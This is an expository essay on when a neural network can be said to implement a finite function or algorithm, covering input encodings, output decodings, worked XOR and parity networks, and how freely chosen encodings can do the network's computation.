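# What it means for a neural network to implement an algorithm: input encodings, output decodings and the capacity of model classes

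## What are the function, the algorithm and the network in such a claim?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple numerical units. Its parameters, a list of adjustable numbers, determine what the function does. Engineers usually find good parameter values by training, which means changing them little by little until the outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers often report that the resulting network adds or sorts, or that it implements some named algorithm.

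A claim about what a network computes can be about a single network or a family of networks. "This network adds three-digit numbers" is about a single network whose parameters all have definite values. "Networks of this kind can add three-digit numbers" is about a family, and it is true as long as at least one member adds three-digit numbers, even if nobody has ever built that member. The two claims are easy to confuse, but they require different evidence.

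Both kinds of claim appear in a public contest that Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs for the smallest transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that can add two ten-digit numbers. Contestants may train their network or set its parameters by hand. The smallest trained entry on the leaderboard has 62 parameters, and the smallest hand-set one has 10. Papailiopoulos regards a hand-set entry as a constructive proof that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not training would find those values, and a trained entry as showing that a network can learn the solution.

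### Finite functions

A function assigns to each element of a set X, its domain, exactly one element of a set Y. If X and Y are both finite, the function is finite, and a table can list all its values. For example, the parity function on strings of three bits is 1 when the string has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise.

| Input | Parity |
|---|---|
| 000 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 |
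| 100 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 |

The table defines the function completely, but it doesn't show how to compute the right-hand column. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to fill in that column, so there are 256 functions from three-bit strings to a single bit, including parity. Addition of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 is also a finite function, whose table has a million rows and 1,999 possible answers.

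The fibre of a function over an answer is the set of all inputs that the function sends to that answer, so every input lies in exactly one fibre. In the table above, parity has two fibres, {000, 011, 101, 110} over 0 and {001, 010, 100, 111} over 1. For addition, the fibre over 3 contains the pairs (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0), the fibre over 999 contains a thousand pairs, and the fibre over 1,998 contains only (999, 999).

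A function is injective, or one-to-one, if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. For example, a function might send north to 000, east to 001, south to 010 and west to 100. It is injective because no two of the four compass points share a string, even though four of the eight three-bit strings go unused.

A function is surjective, or onto, if every element of the answer set is the output for at least one input. For example, counting the ones in the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 gives 0, 1, 1 and 2. This rule is surjective if the answer set is {0, 1, 2}, but not if it is {0, 1, 2, 3}, because no string gives 3. It is not injective in either case, because 01 and 10 both give 1.

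These properties matter because a machine operates on a representation of a number, not on the number itself. Barak (2019), in *Computation and Representation*, a textbook chapter on the theory of computing, requires the map from objects to strings to be one-to-one but not onto, since unused strings do no harm but a string that represents two objects is ambiguous. It is easy to violate this requirement by accident, for example by writing a fraction as the binary form of its numerator followed directly by that of its denominator. Then 4/43 (100 followed by 101011) and 18/11 (10010 followed by 1011) both become 100101011, and no later processing can determine which fraction was meant. Putting a separator between the two numbers fixes this.

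### Networks and families of networks

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024), a neuron multiplies each input by a weight, sums the products, adds a number called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. One classical activation function is the step function h, where h(z) = 1 if z ≥ 0 and h(z) = 0 otherwise. A neuron with this activation "fires" when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold.

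Networks connect neurons, with the outputs of some serving as inputs to others. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, starts from the simplest useful case, a single layer of neurons whose outputs the network multiplies by further coefficients and sums:

f_θ(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_kσ(w_k·x + b_k)

Here x is the list of inputs, σ is the activation function, k is the number of neurons, and θ stands for all the weights w, biases b and coefficients a together. Three neurons with the step activation are enough for three-bit parity. Let every weight be 1, let the biases be −1, −2 and −3, and let the coefficients be 1, −1 and 1. Writing s for x₁ + x₂ + x₃, the network computes

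M(x₁, x₂, x₃) = h(s − 1) − h(s − 2) + h(s − 3).

On the input (1, 0, 1), the sum s is 2, so two of the neurons fire and the output is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. On (1, 1, 1), all three fire and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The output is also correct for the other six rows of the table.

With its fifteen parameters fixed, this network is a function M from an input space A to an output space B. We call M the network map. Changing only the coefficients can change M while the arrangement of the three neurons stays the same. If the coefficients change from (1, −1, 1) to (0, 1, 0), the network outputs h(s − 2), a majority vote that is 1 when at least two of the bits are 1. Of the eight bit strings, the network with coefficients (0, 0, 1) outputs 1 only on (1, 1, 1).

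That arrangement is the architecture. Ye uses the word for f_θ with θ left unspecified, so an architecture is a parametrised class, a family of functions with one member for each choice of parameters. People often use "neural network" for both a member and the family. *Compositional Deep Learning* (2019) separates the two by type. A network in the narrow sense is a function A → B, and a network considered jointly with its parameters is a function P × A → B, where P is the space of possible parameter values. For example, an image classifier of the second type takes n numbers for its parameters and 32 × 32 × 3 numbers for a small colour picture. Training picks a point in P, after which only the picture varies.

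The parameters are also distinct from the function they produce, since different parameters can produce the same function. For example, doubling the weights and bias of a step neuron doesn't change its behaviour, because 2s − 2 reaches zero when s − 1 does. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (2024) uses the word "realization" for the input-output function that an architecture and its parameters together induce, and a claim that a network adds is about this function.

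Every network with fixed parameters computes some function exactly, but it may not be the function named in the claim. The contest requires 99% accuracy on 10,000 random pairs of numbers, and one trained entry, with 95 parameters, scored 99.03%. That network gets about one sum in a hundred wrong, so the function it computes differs from addition on a great many pairs. Even a perfect score would not be enough to show that a network computes addition. There are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers of up to ten digits, so a test of 10,000 covers only one part in 10¹⁶ of them. Any claim about the rest has to be argued from the parameters or generalised from the sample.

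The network's map can also be defined on many more inputs than the problem is. The parity network accepts any three real numbers, and it outputs 1 on (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where parity is undefined. To say that it computes parity, we have to stipulate that the bit string 101 corresponds to the point (1, 0, 1) and that the real number 1 means "odd". These correspondences are obvious in such a small example, but an exact definition of implementing an algorithm has to include them.

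The stipulations are harder to overlook with language models. A language model works on tokens, which are units of text from a fixed finite vocabulary. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a single digit. The prompt is the string of tokens the model receives before it has produced any of its own. A forward pass is one evaluation of the network map with the parameters unchanged. In a language model, it gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and the scores rank the candidates for the next position. An ordinary program outside the network uses the scores to pick a token, appends it to the string and starts another forward pass.

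A sum of two ten-digit numbers can have eleven digits, so a model that writes one digit per token may need eleven forward passes. It then takes both the network and the program that calls it repeatedly to produce the sum. Papailiopoulos's contest rules allow the outer program to loop but require it to be generic, so that the same code would work for another task with other parameters. A loop that lined up the digits or kept track of the carry would be doing part of the addition itself. Anyone who writes "the model adds" therefore has to decide whether M is the map of one forward pass or of the whole loop.

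### Functions and algorithms

An algorithm is a procedure with steps. One way to find the parity of a bit string is to count the ones and then test whether the count is odd. Another is to keep a single bit, initially 0, and flip it at every 1. On the string 1101, the count takes the values 1, 2, 2, 3 and the single bit takes the values 1, 0, 0, 1, so both procedures give the answer 1. They agree on every string, so they compute the same function, but they store different information along the way. The first stores the number of ones so far, which takes up to ten bits on a string of a thousand bits, while the second stores only whether that number is odd, which always takes one bit.

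Two algorithms that compute the same function can take vastly different numbers of steps. Barak compares two programs for multiplication. One adds x to itself y times, and the other uses the school method, which multiplies digit by digit and shifts. For 12 × 7, the first needs seven additions and the second needs two single-digit products, so the difference is small. For a pair of ten-digit numbers, the first needs billions of additions and the second needs a hundred single-digit products.

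Researchers have not settled how finely to divide procedures into algorithms. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two textbook versions of Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor. One repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and the other takes the remainder after division in a single operation. Any program that follows the subtracting version also follows the remainder version, because repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. A program that finds remainders by some other technique follows only the remainder version. In Seiller's view, the two are therefore neither the same algorithm nor wholly separate ones. Outside the theory of computing, "the algorithm" may mean an entire machine learning model, and some authors use the word for the function alone. Below, it always means a procedure.

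It is never hard to find a procedure for a function on a finite domain, because one can look up each answer in a table. *Syntactic sugar, and computing every function* (Barak, 2019) proves the corresponding theorem for Boolean circuits, which are networks of elementary logic gates. Every function from n bits to m bits can be computed by a circuit whose number of gates is at most proportional to m × 2ⁿ. The proof stores the table and builds a circuit to select the right row. Computability therefore doesn't distinguish one finite function from another, and an interesting claim about such a function has to concern something other than whether it can be computed.

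Algorithms for the same function can need circuits of very different sizes. Numbers up to 999 fit into ten bits each, so adding two of them maps twenty input bits to eleven output bits. The lookup construction needs roughly 58 million gates for this. Barak also notes that a circuit that adds column by column and carries needs only nine gates per bit, or ninety in total. A more careful use of the table reduces the number of gates by a factor of about n, the number of input bits, but that number still nearly doubles with each further input bit, while the carrying circuit grows by nine gates for each extra bit in the numbers.

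An algorithm can also be general over input lengths. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, and the three-neuron parity network likewise cannot take a fourth bit. *Loops and infinity* (Barak, 2019) contrasts a circuit for the parity of exactly five bits with a loop of a few lines that keeps one bit of "running parity" and handles a string of any length. No table could do that, since it would need infinitely many rows. People usually mean this kind of generality when they say that a person knows how to add, and a network that is right about every pair of three-digit numbers may or may not have it.

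The algorithm is the way the network produces its answer. Each neuron of the parity network receives the total s and compares it with a threshold, so we can naturally describe the network as counting the ones and then testing the count. It has no state that flips back and forth as it reads each bit. We get that description by reading a formula whose fifteen parameters somebody chose for the purpose. But training can produce billions of parameters with no record of what any of them is for, and even a complete table of inputs and outputs would be the same for a network that counts, one that flips a bit and one that has stored all the rows.

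## When does one network implement a finite function?

The two stipulations that tie the three-neuron network to parity, one for its inputs and one for its outputs, are both functions. An input encoding E sends every problem input in X to a network input in A, and an output decoding D sends every network output in B to an answer in Y. A network with map M implements f through E and D if E is injective, D is surjective and

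f(x) = D(M(E(x))) for every x in X.

The four sets can be drawn as the corners of a square, with X and Y at the top and A and B below them. The function f runs along the top from X to Y, E runs down the left side from X to A, M runs along the bottom from A to B, and D runs up the right side from B to Y. The equation holds if both routes from X to Y take every x to the same element of Y.

This is a working definition. There is no standard one for a single network and a finite function, but similar pairs of conditions appear in theorems about classes of networks. In *Non-Euclidean Universal Approximation*, Kratsios and Bilokopytov (2020) put one fixed map before every network in a class and another after it. For suitable input spaces, the altered class can still approximate every continuous function if the first map is continuous and injective and the second is a continuous surjection with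 a continuous right inverse. *Learning Neural Operators on Riemannian Manifolds* (2023) uses the same pair of conditions for networks whose inputs and outputs are themselves functions.

Reinhardt, Wang and Zech (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Neural Operators*, note that if E is injective and D is surjective, every map f from X to Y has the form D∘g∘E for some g. Because D is surjective, we can pick, for each answer y, one output that D maps to y. We then define g to send E(x) to the output picked for f(x). Because E is injective, this never assigns two different outputs to the same network input. The converse also holds when Y has at least two answers. If E mapped two inputs to the same network input, no g would work for a function that gives them different answers, and if D never produced some answer, no g would work for a function that takes that value. These conditions don't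 guarantee that a network of any given kind computes g.

### What each condition adds

For one particular f, the equation already requires E to send x and x′ to different network inputs whenever f(x) and f(x′) differ. If E sent both to the same input, M would return the same output for both and D would return the same answer, so the equation would fail for at least one of them.

The equation does allow E to merge inputs that f maps to the same value. For three-bit parity, E could send the four strings with an odd number of ones to 1 and the other four to 0. If M then returned its input unchanged, the equation would hold for all eight inputs, even though E would have computed the parity. Requiring E to be injective rules this out. *On The Capacity Of Noisy Computations* (2016) requires an injective encoding so that the encoding cannot compress the inputs into the values of the function. But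 an injective encoding can still compute the answer and pass it to M along with the input.

An encoding can also merge inputs by accident, as happened with the fractions written without a separator. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) avoids this with a self-delimiting code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. One such code writes every bit twice and ends each codeword with 01. The pairs (1, 01) and (10, 1) both give 101 when run together. With this code they become 1101001101 and 1100011101, and a reader can recover each pair.

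Sampling creates a similar problem. *Operator Surrogates* (2026) describes encoders that turn a function into a short list of numbers, typically its values at finitely many points. Two functions that agree at those points then have the same encoding. This may be harmless on a finite set X. The functions sin t and sin 2t are both 0 at every multiple of π, but at π/2 they are 1 and 0, so adding that sample point separates them.

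Only E has to be injective. M may map different inputs to the same output, and for most functions this is natural. Whether M is also injective is a separate question. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves injectivity for the map from a text to a language model's internal representations.

Surjectivity of D means that every answer in Y is the decoding of some possible output. This condition matters only if Y contains answers that f never gives, because otherwise the equation already forces D to be surjective. For example, a spam filter that labels every message "not spam" implements a constant function, and surjectivity requires that some possible output would decode to "spam". Without that requirement, D could decode every output as "not spam", and the network would implement the function whatever it output.

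D doesn't have to be injective, so many outputs can mean the same answer. For example, rounding maps both 6.8 and 7.3 to 7. If a network gives each possible answer a score, the argmax rule picks the answer with the highest score. Under this rule, the score lists (0.2, 3.1, −1) and (5, 5.1, 5) both mean the second answer, and a further rule has to settle ties. The network's output only has to fall in the right region of B. This also leaves a loophole, since a decoding that groups outputs freely could do the computing itself.

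### A network for XOR

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is parity on two bits: it is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network below uses the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0:

M(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

E maps each two-bit string to the corresponding pair of real numbers, and D maps outputs above 1/2 to 1 and all others to 0. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) uses the same threshold to define when a network computes a Boolean function.

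| x | E(x) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | M(E(x)) | D(M(E(x))) | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns agree, E is injective and D is surjective, so M implements XOR through E and D.

The threshold matters once the parameters are slightly off and the outputs are no longer exactly 0 and 1. Let M′ be the network with coefficients 0.9 and −1.7 in place of 1 and −2. Its outputs on the four rows are 0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and D still maps them to 0, 1, 1 and 0. M and M′ are different functions on the real numbers, but both implement XOR.

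The function M implements depends just as much on the encoding. Suppose we write the bit 0 as −1 and the bit 1 as +1. The sums x₁ + x₂ are then −2, 0, 0 and 2, and M outputs 0 in every row. Under this encoding, which is also injective, M implements the constant function 0. "M implements XOR" is therefore shorthand for a claim that names E and D.

It also has to state where E ends and M begins. Both neurons of M use only the sum x₁ + x₂, so the addition could be counted as part of E. But then E would send 01 and 10 to the same number, and the definition would no longer apply, although the calculation hasn't changed. Researchers place this boundary differently. Kratsios and Bilokopytov keep a fixed injective map outside the network, while *Universality of shallow and deep neural networks on non-Euclidean spaces* (2026) makes the corresponding map part of the network and lets it vary.

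### Partial, approximate and mostly correct versions

Some decodings leave part of the output space undecoded. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) starts from a network whose output is always within 1/3 of a Boolean function. It reads outputs up to 1/3 as 0 and outputs from 2/3 upwards as 1, and leaves outputs in between undecoded. With a partial decoding like this, the definition must also require that M(E(x)) can be decoded for every x in X. M′ meets this requirement because its outputs 0, 0.1 and 0.9 all lie outside the gap.

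An exact claim with a partial decoding is no weaker than one with a total decoding, because we can make the decoding total by assigning an arbitrary answer to the leftover outputs. If the decoding leaves a gap around the threshold, the claim also implies that the outputs stay well away from the threshold. With language models, a partial decoding also distinguishes wrong answers from outputs that can't be read as answers. If D reads only strings that consist of a single numeral, then "41" is a wrong answer to 20 + 20, while "about forty" doesn't count as an answer.

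When the answers are real numbers, definitions commonly require only that D(M(E(x))) lie within some tolerance ε of f(x). If the answers are whole numbers and ε is below 1/2, rounding recovers the exact answer. For other real answers, exact computation can require much more depth or width than approximation. Krishnan and Mossel consider a function that multiplies the square roots of the primes selected by a string of n bits. With the primes 2, 3 and 5, the string 101 selects 2 and 5 and gives √10. A ReLU network with n + 1 layers and a fixed width computes this function exactly. Any network of depth d and width w that does so must have w^d at least proportional to 2ⁿ, so a shallow network must be very wide. But if only the first N binary digits of the answer matter, circuits of constant depth and moderate size are enough.

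The lower bound comes from counting paths. Once the weights are fixed, every output is a sum of numbers from a fixed set, which has one number for each of the at most about w^d paths through the network. The 2ⁿ possible answers are independent over the rational numbers, so the set must contain at least 2ⁿ numbers to produce them all. Approximate answers don't have to be independent, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

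Another variant allows wrong answers on some inputs. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) first requires a procedure with suitable parameters to return F(u) for every u in a finite set, and later allows errors on a fraction of them. The strength of such a claim depends on the fraction and on how the inputs are weighted. For example, the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with its output thresholded at 1/2, matches XOR on three of the four inputs but implements OR.

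A network's errors can form a meaningful group even when they affect only a tiny fraction of inputs. Suppose a network adds pairs of ten-digit numbers correctly except when no column produces a carry, so it fails on the sums a child would find easiest. A column of two random digits has no carry with probability 55/100, so all ten columns avoid one with probability 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%. The network would therefore score about 99.75% on random pairs.

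The probability in "correct with high probability" can also be over a random choice of network. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) studies superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. For a fixed circuit and a single fixed input, it bounds the probability, over randomly drawn directions, that any gate's output is wrong.

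Guarantees of this kind can lead to an ordinary claim about one network. Suppose that, for every fixed input, a random network gives a wrong answer with probability at most δ. Then the average share of inputs that a network gets wrong is at most δ, so at least one network gets no more than that share wrong. If δ is also smaller than 1 divided by the number of inputs, the average number of errors per network is below one, so at least one network makes no errors. For the million-row table of three-digit addition, δ would have to be below one in a million.

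### Chaining two implementations

Suppose M₁ implements f: X → Y through E₁ and D₁, and M₂ implements g: Y → Z through E₂ and D₂. Then

g(f(x)) = D₂(M₂(E₂(D₁(M₁(E₁(x)))))).

D₁ decodes the output of M₁ into an answer, and E₂ encodes that answer as an input for M₂. If an outside program does this translation, the networks and the program together implement the composite function. If the output of M₁ goes straight into M₂, then M₁ must produce its answers in the input code of M₂, so that M₁(E₁(x)) = E₂(f(x)) for every x.

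The two XOR networks show why correct decoding isn't enough. One can find the parity of a string by taking the XOR of the first two bits, then the XOR of that result and the third bit, and so on. M outputs exactly 0 or 1, the same numbers E uses for bits, so a chain of copies of M computes parity correctly at any length. M′ also implements XOR through E and D, but on the string 10000000 the first copy of M′ outputs 0.9, the second 0.81, and the seventh 0.9⁷, or about 0.478. D decodes this as 0, although the parity of the string is 1.

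Two extra neurons fix the problem. The function

r(z) = ReLU(2z − 1/2) − ReLU(2z − 3/2)

is 0 for every z up to 1/4 and 1 for every z from 3/4 upwards. If we apply r after each copy of M′, it turns 0.9 into 1 and 0.1 into 0, and the chain works at any length.

Published constructions also ensure that the output of each step is encoded correctly for the next. Krishnan and Mossel build logic gates whose outputs are exactly 0 or 1, so a network of these gates simulates a whole circuit without error. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) turns each statement of a simple program into a network that takes the list of the program's variables and returns the updated list, which is the form the next statement needs. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, use a codebook in which E maps each symbol of a small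 computing system to its own string of tokens and D reverses the mapping. They require the language model to output the same strings because its outputs later become its inputs.

When the intermediate values are only approximate, a claim about a single step needs two tolerances. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) defines the emulation of a circuit "with precision ε_in → ε_out" to mean that if the input represents the right bits to within ε_in, the output does so to within ε_out. Two such steps can be chained if they share a code and the first step's output error is no larger than the input error the second allows. The exact network M turns an error of δ in each input into an error of up to 2δ. For example, at (1 − δ, 1 − δ) it outputs 2δ instead of 0. Without correction, errors could therefore double at every step. Applying r after M leaves no output error when the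 input errors are at most 1/8.

Correction layers do the same job on a larger scale. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a construction by Hänni and colleagues that alternates computing layers with layers that round the values back towards 0 or 1. Such a network can be narrower than the circuit it emulates, provided few of the circuit's bits are 1 at any time, and its output is correct on all but a negligible fraction of permitted inputs.

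When very few features are active, the best threshold for reading such bits is above 1/2, because there are many more chances to read a 0 as a 1 than the reverse. For a million features of which a hundred are active, the formula in *The Ball and the Box*, which holds in the limit of large circuits, gives a best threshold of about 0.63. Using this threshold instead of 1/2 reduces the number of dimensions required from about 11,000 to about 6,900.

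### Two related definitions

*A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) defines what it means for a network to encode a knowledge base, which is a set of logical sentences. Its "encoding function" maps each state of the network to a set of interpretations, so it plays the role of D, not E. An interpretation assigns true or false to each basic statement. The definition collects the interpretations of the states that the network eventually settles into or keeps revisiting. The network is a "neural model" of the knowledge base if there is at least one such interpretation and all of them make the sentences true. It is a "semantic encoding" if these interpretations also determine everything that follows from the knowledge base.

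In one of their examples, a network has two neurons, A and B, whose values stand for the truth of two statements. From any starting state, it ends up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1). These states correspond to exactly the interpretations in which A and B are both true or both false, so the network semantically encodes the sentence "A and B have the same truth value". A network that settled at (0, 0) would be a neural model of that sentence but not a semantic encoding, because its only interpretation also makes "A is false" true, which doesn't follow from the sentence.

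XOR fits this scheme too. For networks without loops, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, take the relevant states to be pairs of inputs and outputs. Reading the four pairs of M with the threshold 1/2 gives the four interpretations that satisfy "the output is true if and only if exactly one input is true". The scheme treats a function as a constraint on inputs and outputs together, and it can also handle constraints that aren't functions. The encoding function doesn't have to be injective or surjective. Odense and d'Avila Garcez leave restrictions on the encoding function to each application, and note that without restrictions an encoding always exists if the network has a single stable state.

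*Emergent Models* (Bocchese, Giacobbo and colleagues, 2026) uses an encoder and a decoder much like E and D. Its models are simple dynamical systems, for example a row of cells that all update by the same local rule. The encoder writes the input into the system's state, where it combines with a stored starting pattern called the program. The system runs until it meets a halting condition, and the decoder reads the answer from the final state. Here M is the whole run, not a single update. One of the systems represents the number 10 by a red cell ten places from a fixed origin, and its answer is the position of the rightmost red cell when it halts, which is 20 in the paper's illustration. This encoder is injective because different numbers put the red cell in different places, but the decoder maps many final rows to the same answer.

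Bocchese and colleagues require the encoder and decoder to be simple, computable for every argument and compatible with the system's dynamics, but don't require them to be injective or surjective. An injectivity requirement would have to apply to the program and encoded input together, because the system starts from that combined state. Their criterion for computing a function requires only that some setting of the parameters succeed, but it is stricter than the working definition about undefined values. If the target function has no value for some input, the model must have none either, for example by never halting. The working definition places no condition on network inputs outside the range of E, so M can do anything there.

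## Can the encoding and decoding do the network's work?

The encoding and decoding can do the network's computation if we may choose them freely. The definition requires E to be injective and D to be surjective, but it doesn't limit what either may compute. Almost any network that works with real numbers therefore implements every finite function, given a suitable encoding and decoding for each, so the definition excludes almost nothing for such networks. We know of no published source for the proof below or for the counting condition that follows it, but both need only elementary mathematics.

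### One neuron for every finite function

Suppose M is continuous and not constant, and its input space A is connected (all in one piece, like the real line or the space of lists of n real numbers). Then M has at least two different outputs, p and q. The distance from M's output to p is 0 for some input and |q − p| for another. Because M is continuous and A is connected, the distance also takes every value in between, so M has infinitely many different outputs.

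Now take any finite function f: X → Y. For each x in X, choose an output b_x of M, a different one for each x. Let E(x) be any network input that M sends to b_x, and let D(b_x) = f(x). If Y contains answers that f never gives, let D send one unused output to each of them, and let it send all remaining outputs to any answer at all. Then

D(M(E(x))) = D(b_x) = f(x) for every x in X.

D is surjective by construction. E is injective because M sends E(x) and E(x′) to different outputs whenever x and x′ differ. So M implements f.

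The proof covers all non-constant networks of ReLU neurons, because they are continuous. So a network with random parameters and a network trained to recognise cats both implement three-digit addition and the function that factorises every thousand-digit number.

The simplest case is M(a) = a, a single neuron that returns its input unchanged. The table gives two ways to make it implement three-bit parity.

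| x | Parity | E₁(x) | E₂(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 011 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 101 | 0 | 5 | −3 |
| 110 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| 111 | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The neuron does nothing under either encoding. E₁ maps each string to the number it represents in binary. Its decoding, D₁, sends 1, 2, 4 and 7 to 1 and every other real number to 0, so D₁ contains the whole parity table. E₂ maps strings with an odd number of ones to positive numbers and the others to negative numbers. Its decoding only has to check the sign, but applying E₂ requires working out the parity first.

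If we keep E₁ and change only the decoding, the same neuron implements any of the other 255 functions from three bits to one. So if we know only that M implements parity through some E and some D, we know little more than that M is not constant. Specifying E and D makes this a claim about how M behaves at eight particular points, though for this neuron the claim has little to do with parity.

The construction also can't give us answers we don't already have. We need the parity of all eight strings to write down D₁, and we would have to factorise numbers ourselves to make the cat network factorise them.

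### Counting the inputs

The proof relies on continuity, but not every network is continuous. A step neuron jumps from 0 to 1, a language model takes strings of tokens, and a real computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. An exact condition covers these cases too.

M implements f through some encoding and some decoding if and only if we can choose non-empty, disjoint sets of outputs B_y, one for each answer y in Y, such that M maps at least as many network inputs into B_y as f maps problem inputs to y. If f never gives the answer y, B_y can consist of any leftover output, even one that M never produces.

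To see that the condition is necessary, suppose M implements f through E and D, and let B_y be the set of outputs that D maps to y. These sets are disjoint, and none is empty because D is surjective. E is injective and maps the problem inputs with answer y to network inputs that M maps into B_y, so there must be at least as many such network inputs as problem inputs with answer y. Conversely, if such sets exist, let E map each problem input with answer y to a different network input that M maps into B_y. Then let D map every output in B_y to y, and every output outside these sets to any answer.

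For example, the step neuron h(a) has only two outputs, but infinitely many real inputs produce each one. It therefore implements every finite function that gives at most two different answers, such as testing whether a number below a billion is prime, but no function that gives three.

The condition also shows what finite precision rules out. A 32-bit number has at most 2³² values, or about 4.3 billion, so M(a) = a still implements the million-row table of three-digit addition. It doesn't implement addition of ten-digit numbers, because there are 10²⁰ pairs to encode and even a 64-bit number has only about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values. Two 64-bit inputs would be more than enough.

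On small finite sets, the condition can separate familiar functions. Suppose a network accepts only pairs of bits, outputs only 0 or 1, and computes AND. It sends three inputs to 0 and one to 1. OR sends one input to 0 and three to 1, so the network implements OR if D swaps the two outputs. E can be the map that flips both bits. On the input 01, E gives 10, AND gives 0, and D turns this into 1, the correct value for OR.

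XOR outputs 1 for two of its four inputs and 0 for the other two, while AND outputs 1 for only one. So if the encoding must keep the four inputs distinct, no encoding and decoding make this AND network implement XOR, even if the decoding swaps 0 and 1.

The sixteen functions from two bits to one fall into three groups by the sizes of their fibres. Eight, including AND and OR, split the inputs three to one, six split them two to two, and two are constant. A network that accepts only two bits and outputs only 0 or 1 implements exactly the functions in its own group.

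XOR shares its group with the function that returns the first bit and ignores the second. The network M(a₁, a₂) = a₁ therefore implements XOR, for example through

E(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ XOR x₂, x₂),

with D leaving the output unchanged. This encoding is injective, since we can recover x₁ by taking the XOR of the two encoded bits.

Even the negative result for AND depends on the network having no spare inputs. Suppose the network has a third input bit, which it ignores, and computes AND on the first two. It now maps six inputs to 0 and two to 1. If we encode 01 as 110, 10 as 111, 00 as 000 and 11 as 001, the network implements XOR. An AND network built from a step neuron, h(a₁ + a₂ − 2), can also implement XOR if we allow any real numbers as inputs.

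Multiplication and addition of single digits give a slightly larger example. Suppose M multiplies two digits from 0 to 9 and accepts only such pairs. Both operations have 100 possible inputs, so the encoding must use every pair M accepts. M sends the 19 pairs that contain a zero to 0. If the decoding assigns 0 to one of the sums, only 81 pairs remain for the other eighteen sums, which need at least 90. If it doesn't assign 0 to any sum, only 81 pairs are available for all 100 inputs. M therefore can't implement addition of two digits. A network that adds two digits can't implement multiplication either, since there are 37 different products and only 19 different sums.

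With more numbers available, addition can implement multiplication, and engineers relied on this for centuries. A slide rule multiplies two positive numbers by adding lengths proportional to their logarithms. Here E replaces each number by its logarithm, M adds, and D finds the number whose logarithm is the total. Most people would agree that a slide rule multiplies, even though its printed scales convert the numbers to logarithms and back. So an encoding isn't disqualified merely because it contributes to the computation.

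### Encodings that carry the answer

An injective encoding can still include the answer along with the input. One example is E(x) = (x, f(x)), with f(x) written as a number. A network that returns only the last coordinate then implements f, and D just has to read off the number.

Something similar can happen with a language model that reliably answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a simple sum is correct. We encode each prime number as a question with a correct sum, so that 7 becomes "Is 7 + 1 equal to 8?", and every other number as a question with a wrong one, so that 9 becomes "Is 9 + 1 equal to 11?" Different numbers get different prompts. If D reads "yes" as "prime" and "no" as "not prime", the model implements a test for primality, even though it only checks sums and we had to test each number ourselves to write its prompt.

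An encoding may carry only part of the work. No single step neuron computes XOR from x₁ and x₂ alone. A neuron's total is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, so its totals at 00 and 11 add up to the same number as its totals at 01 and 10. For XOR, both totals in the first pair would have to be negative and both in the second at least 0, which is impossible. But if the encoding also supplies the product x₁x₂, one neuron is enough:

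h(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − 1/2).

The total is 1/2 at 01 and 10, so the neuron fires, and −1/2 at 00 and 11, so it doesn't. The product x₁x₂ is the AND of the two bits, so the encoding computes one logic gate and the neuron computes the rest.

The same approach works for any number of bits. On three bits, for instance, parity is

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃.

On 111, this gives 3 − 6 + 4 = 1. Every function from n bits to one bit has a formula like this, so if E supplies all the products, a single neuron can compute any such function. E doesn't depend on f, and for most functions none of its coordinates equals f. But although E does the work of combining the bits, the neuron still has to store the weights, and it may need a separate one for each of E's 2ⁿ − 1 coordinates, which is more than a million for twenty bits.

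### Can injective codes compute?

Researchers encountered this problem in the 1950s while studying how to compute reliably with unreliable components. In 1958, Peter Elias asked whether one could encode the inputs to a noisy device so that a decoder could almost always recover the right result, without the code growing arbitrarily long relative to the inputs. A perfectly reliable encoder or decoder could do the computation itself, which would make the question pointless. To prevent this, *On The Capacity Of Noisy Computations* recounts, Elias and several successors encoded each operand separately and required the decoding to be bijective. They found that under these restrictions, some operations, such as AND, need arbitrarily long codes to make errors arbitrarily rare.

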